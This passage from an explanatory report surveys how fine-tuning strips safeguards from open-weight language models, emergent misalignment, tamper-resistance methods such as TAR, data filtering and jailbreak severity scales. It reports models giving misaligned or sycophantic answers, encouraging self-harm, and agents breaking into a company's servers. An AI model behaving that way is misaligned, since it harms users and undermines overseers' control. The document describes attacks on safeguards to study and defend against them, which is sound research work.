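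Suppose the damage to refusals is *y*²/2, since a well-trained model is at a minimum where any movement increases the damage. The damage is then about 0.005 at *t* = 1 and 0.08 at *t* = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It requires three conditions:

- refusals depend strongly on a few directions;
- the first updates almost avoid those directions;
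- the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them.

Under these conditions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. This could explain why a model seems stable for a few steps and then fails quickly. It also suggests why a defence that blocks a fixed list of sensitive directions may fail, since the directions turn as the parameters change and the defender would have to keep recomputing them.

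The proof doesn't establish that real fine-tuning meets the third condition. Springer and colleagues found evidence for the first condition in real models, but measuring the curvature required too much computation. They also assume, for simplicity, that the original model is perfectly trained to behave safely, though they say weaker assumptions would be enough. Their claim that erosion is "structurally inevitable" therefore applies only when the conditions are met.

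The experiments used two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and seven datasets. An overlap score measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. When training updated all the parameters, the score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the milder ones, although it missed one damaging selection from Alpaca. It did not clearly work for LoRA, a popular and less compute-intensive method that trains a small set of added parameters.

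The score supports the claim that movement in these directions does damage, but it doesn't show that curvature caused the movement. Springer and colleagues also present the score as a way to assess risk in advance. The calculation uses the change in the model's weights, so it requires fine-tuning the model first, but it can provide a warning before any safety test.

They reject resemblance as a full explanation because tasks that look alike can affect safety very differently. The two accounts are compatible if resemblance is one of several things that push updates towards sensitive directions. The account based on opening words describes what changes in the answers, so it could be true alongside either. It has the most direct experimental support, though mainly from two model families from 2023 and 2024.

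*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the later calculations that turn it into a refusal. This may explain how the internal changes affect the model's answers. If so, a model with weakened safeguards may still represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway, and a repair would only have to restore the connection between that representation and refusal.

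### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. Fraser and colleagues report that the model then gave misaligned responses to several unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior broadly.

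Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for a safe dose of a drug. An assistant that has only lost its refusals gives the right dose, but would also help a poisoner who asked. An assistant with emergent misalignment might give the nurse dangerous advice, even if its training data never mentioned medicine. A test that uses only harmful requests could miss emergent misalignment.

If the hospital had trained the assistant on wrong doses, a wrong dose would not be emergent, because the model would be repeating what it learned. Wrong advice about a different drug would be a borderline case. If training on bad medical advice led the model to encourage reckless investments, the change would clearly have spread beyond the subject of the training.

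Researchers don't always distinguish the two problems. Springer and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and presented the results as evidence about emergent misalignment. Training on this advice made the models about as harmful as training on openly harmful data did. But the test used 520 harmful requests, so it mainly measured whether the models had stopped refusing.

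A model could also give bad answers because it has become less competent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark published in November 2026, checks for this by testing ability alongside behaviour and flagging any model whose ability score has fallen by more than five percentage points. It also compares models trained on misalignment-inducing answers with models trained similarly on different answers. Lost ability explained only a small part of the changes in behaviour, and almost none of the changes in flattery or discrimination. The content of the training answers seems to have mattered more.

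This does not explain why training on narrow content changes a model's behavior more broadly. Springer and colleagues discuss one explanation, that training changes the model's "persona", a general manner of behaving that affects answers on every subject. Other researchers identified such shifts by examining the model's internal features. Springer and colleagues argue that their geometry explains why the shifts happen, but an experiment that measures refusals cannot show whether they are right.

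### Measuring a fine-tuned model

Safety scores for fine-tuned models can change for reasons as trivial as the random seed, a number that determines chance details of training. Fraser and colleagues trained two small open-weight models on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run five times with different seeds, and then gave each version 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, although the data and all other settings were the same.

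Repeating the test on a single model also gave different results, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The scores of fine-tuned models varied more than those of the originals. Increasing the randomness made the Llama models fulfil more unsafe requests on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

Fine-tuning still made the models substantially less safe in every one of these comparisons, so there is no doubt that it erodes safeguards, but small differences between methods are doubtful. The gaps that Hsiung and colleagues found are about as large as the gap between Fraser and colleagues' luckiest and unluckiest seeds, and Hsiung and colleagues report only one score for each combination. The consistency of their results across many combinations is better evidence than any single gap.

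Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to write sensibly, which makes it harder to measure how much its safeguards have weakened. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 60 afterward. Of the 40 answers it now gives, 20 are useful to a criminal and 20 are nonsense. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal gives 40 failures, while counting only usable answers gives 20. Both counts are correct, but only the second measures how much help a criminal would get.

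*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found such incoherent answers in practice and found that automated judges assess them unreliably. Its conclusions also changed with the choice of benchmark and judge. Lost capability can also make a model look safer. Qi and Zeng's team found that longer training on Alpaca didn't always produce more harmful answers, and suspected that the model had become worse at answering harmful requests.

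A coherent answer that fulfils a harmful request may still do little harm. Fraser and colleagues describe a Llama model that complied with a request for hate speech but wrote something essentially harmless, while a Mistral model's answer was highly toxic. The test counted both as failures. Developers should therefore report refusals, the harmfulness of answers and general ability separately. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds.

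### Medical models

Fine-tuning on ordinary medical data can seriously weaken a model's safeguards in ways that medical tests don't reveal. *SafeTune* (2026) reports the effects of training a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal substances. Its score on a medical examination fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%.

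Medical training doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for Google's MedGemma depended on its size. Medical training did not significantly improve safety overall. The UltraMedical result suggests that developers can specialise a model without making it less safe, but buyers cannot assume they have.

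### Restoring refusals

Developers can reduce the damage fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards by mixing examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and Zeng's team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 openly harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples lowered the share of answers given the worst rating from 91.8% to 23.0%. When they used the Alpaca dataset instead, adding 500 safety examples lowered the share from 31.8% to 19.7%, but adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

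How much safety examples help depends heavily on the fine-tuning task. In Hsiung and colleagues' tests of the smaller Llama 2 model with the full set of safety data, making safety examples 3% of the fine-tuning data reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 2.7% after training on conversation summaries, but only from 32.3% to 21.7% after training on Alpaca.

Realignment means restoring safe behaviour after the damage has happened. One quick method, task arithmetic, works directly on the parameters:

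repaired parameters = eroded parameters + strength × safety direction

The safety direction is a list of parameter changes associated with safer behaviour, and the strength is how much of them to add. *SafeTune* tested such repairs on the medical model.

| Medical model | Refusals, first set of harmful requests | Refusals, second set | Medical examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
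| After medical training | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Repaired with task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| Repaired with RESTA, a related method | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |

Task arithmetic took 2.9 seconds and recovered about half of the lost refusals on the first set of requests and a third on the second. RESTA helped slightly on the first set but made the model worse on the second set and in medicine. A third method, SafeMerge, blends the parameters layer by layer, based on how closely each layer's changes match the safety direction. *SafeTune* reports that SafeMerge brought refusals back towards the original level in under five seconds and left medical accuracy essentially unchanged.

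Any hospital that has the weights can afford these repairs, but they can make the model worse. In a separate run, the researchers applied task arithmetic at full strength without first adjusting it to the model. Refusals fell to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%, so the repair did more damage than the medical training had. Someone who removed the refusals on purpose will also not restore them, so other researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive changes to the parameters. A hospital that wants the refusals back should rerun both the safety tests and the medical tests after every repair, and keep a copy of the earlier parameters in case the repair fails.

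## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the model

Tamper resistance, a safeguard's ability to survive deliberate changes to a model's parameters, matters most for open-weight models. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model stays safe after many kinds of strong attack by someone with limited computing power. The model must also stay useful, because overwriting its parameters with random numbers would prevent misuse but also make it useless for anything else.

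Resistance to jailbreak prompts is separate from resistance to fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues tested three models that resisted jailbreaks until they were fine-tuned, after which 73% to 85% of jailbreaks succeeded. Conversely, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used attacks that involved no fine-tuning on models defended against harmful fine-tuning. These simple, well-known methods raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that people who run a model on their own computers can also manipulate its intermediate calculations, which takes far fewer resources than training it.

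### Why a claim needs a budget

Enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little unless it specifies a limit on the attacker's resources. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare such claims to the ratings of household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives.

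Researchers usually measure an attack by its number of training steps, each of which is one update of the model's parameters. But the amount of text processed in each step varies. An attack of 10,000 steps uses 300 million tokens if each step processes 30,000, but only 30 million if each step processes 3,000.

Attack budgets are easier to compare in money. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. If each processor costs $3 an hour to rent, that comes to about $100 (2 × 17 × $3). Collecting suitable training text may cost far more, so a budget should state the cost of data separately.

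### The argument that open weights mean no safeguards

Many people argue that a developer who releases a model's weights has in effect released a model without safeguards. The argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who has the weights can change them.
2. A modest amount of training restores behaviour that safety training suppressed.
3. Nobody can recall the copies once they are public.

The first premise is true of every open-weight model. Changing a large model takes hardware and some skill, but only one person has to do it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so an attacker can often download one. The premise stops being true only if the developer withholds at least part of the model. In a split deployment, for example, part of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's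 server. The constant communication between them slows the model, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

The second premise holds for refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) confirmed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that further training of the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its abilities. But the premise may not hold for knowledge that a model never acquired.

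Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text can show whether knowledge is absent or suppressed. If a model can answer virology questions again after training on cookery articles, it must have kept the knowledge, because the articles could not have taught it. Qi and Wei's team used this test on RepNoise, a defence that was meant to remove harmful information. Training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained models without the dangerous material from the start, and fine-tuning those models on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring out any of the missing knowledge.

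The third premise is also true in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with the larger version of gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A website can make a model harder to find by no longer offering it, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies.

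So a developer deciding whether to release weights should count refusals as almost no protection. Not every release is dangerous, though. A model without dangerous abilities is of little use to attackers even if it never refuses, and a model that only matches others already in circulation gives them little they couldn't get elsewhere.

Removing restrictions can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff turned to open-weight models to investigate. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the investigation as an attack. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while acknowledging "real and distinct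 risks".

### Training against simulated tampering

One way to make a safeguard last is to train the model so that harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress. Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called TAR, which resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers except that the simulated attacker changes the parameters rather than the input. For dangerous knowledge, it works like this:

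1. The developer first trains the model to scramble its internal representation of dangerous topics.
2. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. It measures how well the attacked copy handles text on those topics.
4. It then adjusts the original model so that the next attacked copy will do worse.

The software repeats the last three steps 750 times with varied attacks. The quantity it tries to minimise is:

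*a* × average loss measuring danger after an attack + *b* × loss measuring damage to ordinary abilities

The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. Computing exactly how a change to the original would affect the attacked copy is too complicated, so the software treats the attacker's changes as a fixed amount added to the original parameters.

The choice of danger measure made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, which hindered the simulated attacker throughout. When the aim was instead to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then quickly fell again.

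The researchers applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and tested it with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything hazardous. A model that guesses at random would score about 25% on it.

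| Field | WMDP score without a defence | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

An older method of removing knowledge did almost as well in biology before the attacks, leaving the model with a score of 31.2%, but the attacks raised it to 64.9%. TAR's advantage came with a large loss of general knowledge, averaging 10.6 percentage points. TAR also did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model trained with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

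### How the result changed on retesting

Qi and Wei's team retested the biology version using the model and code its developers had released. They ran three of the published attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The published scores fell within the range they observed, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result, so the average result is a poor measure of security. If a defence makes four runs in five fail, the attacker's computing bill rises about fivefold, which is little obstacle when a run costs $100. The average also included many similar attacks. In the version of the claim that Qi and Wei's team examined, 20 of 28 attacks used the same method on the same data with different settings.

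Scores also depended on how the testers asked the questions. An earlier release of the protected model scored about 25% when software checked only the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45% when the questions arrived in the model's normal chat format and someone read the whole answer. That score alone is weak evidence of knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Scores above 60% are harder to explain that way. The later release no longer had this weakness, but it had become too sensitive to harmless questions about biology.

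TAR seems to have worked partly by making an attacker's first training steps unstable, which can defeat a particular attack without removing any knowledge from the model. Qi and Wei's team recovered much of the lost score by fine-tuning on material the model was never supposed to forget.

Casper and colleagues put the best resistance confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps of fine-tuning, although developers of defences often report thousands. Training a model to resist changes may still be useful against accidental loss of safeguards. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters, for example, isn't trying to defeat a safeguard and won't keep retraining the model until the safeguard fails.

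### Filtering dangerous material before pretraining

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

The filter first searched each document for terms on a list. About 92% of pretraining documents passed this quick check. The rest could go to a small classifier that assessed whether the content was actually dangerous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document that failed the first check. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

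The filtered models scored near chance on biological-threat questions when the answer options were not shown. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the defences that O'Brien and colleagues had added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, but their tests of ordinary biology left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap so much with the filtered material. A hospital laboratory that works on viruses might therefore notice a loss that the tests could not detect.

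O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They argue that good training text could be the real obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. This obstacle is plausible for a lone attacker with no background in biology, but it offers less protection once one group has assembled the text, because that group can publish the text or the retrained model. Nobody has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

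The results also come from one subject and from models that are weak for their size. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Halving the text still leaves plenty to learn from, so this doesn't refute the stricter approach, but developers cannot assume that partial filtering will help.

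Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for removing general tendencies. Removing toxic text does not reliably prevent a model from writing insults, and sometimes makes the model easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. Hacking knowledge is also difficult to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

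### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a user can restore filtered knowledge through the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well with the summaries.

Circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, was a partial remedy. Models with both defences resisted answering even when given the summary. But circuit breaking does not survive much fine-tuning, and no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

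How much this weakness matters depends on what help the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who has found the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is convincing when the attacker needs a single fact, but less so when a novice needs a model to find twenty papers, reject the misleading ones and combine the rest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a field may be worse at such searches, as human novices are, but they know of no test of this in large models.

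### Testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot control how others modify an open-weight model, but it can try the worst modifications itself before deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

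They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models that anyone could already download. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3 overall but slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available but would not significantly advance them. Before OpenAI released it, an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High threshold in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

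Testing a deliberately modified model is much more informative than counting the released model's refusals, but it gives an estimate rather than a true upper limit. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, and a later attacker may know better methods. Comparing each release with existing models can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If each new release scores only two points higher than the best open-weight model before it, no single release looks important, but ten of them raise the score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend judging a model's absolute danger as well.

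Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a related policy for its Inkling models. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the outside world is ready for it, and favours releasing models in stages. This lets a developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still reverse its decision, which it can no longer do once the weights are public.

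Outside checks may also be weaker for open-weight models. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that the US government told developers in August 2026 that it would not run its voluntary safety tests on such models. Meta, which released the open-weight Muse Glimmer that month, said it would let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases.

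### What a fine-tuning service can do

A company that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights has more options, because it sees the customer's data and runs the training itself.

It can screen the data first, but a simple rule soon runs into trouble. Suppose a hospital uploads 8,000 medical consultations and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless examples:

8,000 × 0.005 = 40 false alarms

A company that rejected every file with a flagged example would reject almost every large medical dataset. If it accepted files with up to 40 flagged examples, it would admit an attacker's file with ten openly harmful ones, which was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. Deleting the flagged examples and training on the rest avoids both problems. It doesn't help with examples that look harmless, and Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised training data as an unsolved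 problem.

The company can also test the fine-tuned model and withhold it if its refusal rate has fallen too far below the original's. These tests catch damage from disguised training data but not a backdoor, and the company has to repeat them whenever the customer trains the model again.

Because the company runs the training, it can add examples of refusals to the data or limit how much training changes the first words of the model's answers, and the customer cannot skip these protections. They suit customers who might weaken a model by accident, but added refusals only partly offset deliberately harmful data.

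Access rules, such as identity checks, can also limit who may fine-tune which model. They discourage people who fear being traced, but a verified customer can still have bad intentions or lose control of an account. A small clinic may also struggle with checks designed for large institutions.

O'Brien and colleagues propose another use of access rules. A company could filter dangerous biology out of a hosted model's training data and let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing the missing knowledge. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers, while other customers would get the model without the database. This protects only information that outsiders cannot easily find, since a customer who already has the right papers can paste them into the prompt.

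## Severity: how serious is a given bypass?

The severity of a bypass is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow:

severity = harm an attacker could do with the bypass − harm the same attacker could do without it

An attack success rate measures how often a bypass works, not how serious it is. Suppose one jailbreak works every time but only gets a model to list household cleaners that people shouldn't mix, which the labels already warn about. Another works once in 200 attempts but gets the model to find an unknown flaw in software that most hospitals use. The second is more serious despite its 0.5% success rate, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to find the flaw only once, and that could lead to a disaster.

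Severity also depends on the attacker's skill. Working attack code may save an expert an afternoon but let a novice do something they could not have done alone. In June 2026, a dispute over how much one bypass added to what attackers could already do took a commercial model off the market for 19 days.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

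On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order that placed both models under export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, attributes the order to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

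The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It says the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that developers would have to stop releasing new models if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

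Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* gives a second-hand account of the government's reasons: Anthropic had warned that the model's full abilities could cause serious harm, and the Amazon report convinced officials that jailbreaks unlocking those abilities were imminent. *Fable 5 is back* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware headline in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak before the government imposed the controls. Anthropic said in its statement that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result. Both claims could be true if Anthropic knew of the technique and considered it too minor to fix.

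On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier trained to block the Amazon technique. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users then complained that coding tasks and even basic biology questions were blocked.

### How much of the account depends on Anthropic

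The main evidence that the bypass was minor comes from Anthropic itself, which reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration of an attack. The statement of 12 June had not mentioned that demonstration.

Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison supports a narrower conclusion. If weaker models can find the same flaws, those particular answers gave an attacker nothing new. The same technique might still have found harder flaws in other software, and a test on easy flaws would not reveal this. Anthropic's announcement does not describe how the company checked its claim or how it prompted the weaker models. The prompts matter because a model that is told which file to look in has an easier task than one that has to search a whole program.

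The outside confirmation is also weaker than it can appear. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's announcement says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls after a fix to one technique, which suggests that officials no longer saw an urgent danger. However, Anthropic had also promised them earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks, and those promises may have influenced the decision.

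Officials and Anthropic seem to have judged the bypass on different grounds. Anthropic asked what it gave an attacker, while officials, according to Paubox, treated it as a sign that worse ones would follow. A minor bypass can be a warning, but Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely for every model, so finding one within three days was weak evidence that someone was about to find a serious one.

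### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It developed the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many distinct targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work?
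- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

A capability gain of 4, the highest score, means that the jailbreak produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses the results. The score falls if much of the output is wrong. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 suspected flaws and only three are real. The attacker needs an expert to find those three, and an attacker who already has one gains less from the model.

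Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak could produce excellent attack code but require weeks of expert prompting. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. For discoverability, a technique gets full marks if it is already public and 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it secret.

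Assessors add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is 0, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. If Anthropic's comparison was sound, the Amazon finding would be CJS-0, however easy the technique was to use.

Simply adding the scores doesn't fit that intention well. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 1 for ease of weaponization, and another scores 2 for capability gain and 1 for everything else. Both total 5, although the first, which helps experts, may be far more dangerous. Assessors can correct for this because the calculated level is a minimum. They may raise it if a single result is dangerous enough by itself, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with other known ones.

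### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that programs worldwide used. The flaw let outsiders run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it then, the result would have been expert work with severe consequences, which fits the description of a 4 for capability gain.

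The other scores could still have been low. The technique would score 0 for breadth if it found only this flaw, and 0 for discoverability if its discoverer kept it secret. The total might then understate the danger. Anthropic lists a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one reason to raise the severity level, so an assessor could have moved the jailbreak up to critical.

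If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, its output would be the same, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

Anthropic's scale rates what the model adds, so a jailbreak can score zero even when the flaw it finds is dangerous. When Log4Shell was made public, attackers learned of it while many servers were still unrepaired. A jailbreak that could find it lost most of its value to them just as the flaw became most dangerous. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws themselves from 0 to 10, gave Log4Shell a 10, and that rating stayed the same after scanners could detect it.

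### The Frontier Model Forum's framework and a rival score

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists the framework's four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These closely follow Anthropic's factors. The Forum invited comments until 21 December.

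The frameworks differ mainly in how they combine ratings. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), each factor gets a rating from 0 to 3, and the rating for capability gain limits the overall result. A jailbreak that adds little capability therefore cannot reach a high level just because it is well known and easy to use. Anthropic adds the ratings together, so being well known and easy to use can make up for a small capability gain.

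The limit prevents alarm over trivial jailbreaks, but it may also hide widespread minor harm. If a public jailbreak helps 10,000 criminals each do an extra $1,000 of damage, the total equals that of one expert attack that causes $10 million of damage. A rating based mainly on how much a jailbreak helps each attacker would rank the public jailbreak much lower.

0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them without including capability gain. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the example of a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, transfers to two of three subjects, and produces answers containing, on average, 80% of the forbidden content sought. Vendor spread counts for 25% of the score, model spread for 15%, and transfer and completeness for 30% each, so this technique scores 6.95 out of 10.

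| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the rating | Gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of use, ease of discovery | Much the same four factors | Spread across vendors and models, transfer to other subjects, completeness of answers |
| How the ratings combine | Addition, with discretion to raise the level | Capability gain limits the result | Weighted sum from 0 to 10 |
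| A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools | CJS-0 | Lowest ratings | Can still score highly |

0DIN's score is good for judging how widely a technique works. It doesn't measure whether the answers are useful, because an answer that repeats a textbook in full gets a high mark for completeness.

### Should severity depend on what other tools can do?

The argument for a relative scale is that blocking an answer prevents harm only if the attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere, so a bypass that duplicates an available tool does no additional harm. In cybersecurity, another reason not to block such answers is that if many models can find a flaw, attackers probably can too, and the software's owner benefits from finding it first.

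The tools available to attackers keep improving. A jailbroken answer that would have been alarming in 2024 may score zero in 2026 because several public models can now match it, even though it can do as much damage as before. OpenAI's researchers recognised the same problem when they compared gpt-oss with earlier open-weight models. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), written before the Forum had a jailbreak scale, describes the "baselining challenge", the difficulty of choosing a baseline, as an open question.

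Supporters of a relative scale can reply that a fixed baseline would soon be useless. Assessors who still compared models with the tools of 2021 would have to rate almost every jailbreak of a modern model as critical, and could not tell which to fix first. This argument justifies using a relative score to prioritise repairs, but it gives little support for using one to decide whether a model is safe to release, which depends on the total danger. Developers could publish both judgements and date the relative one, so that readers know which tools were used as the baseline.

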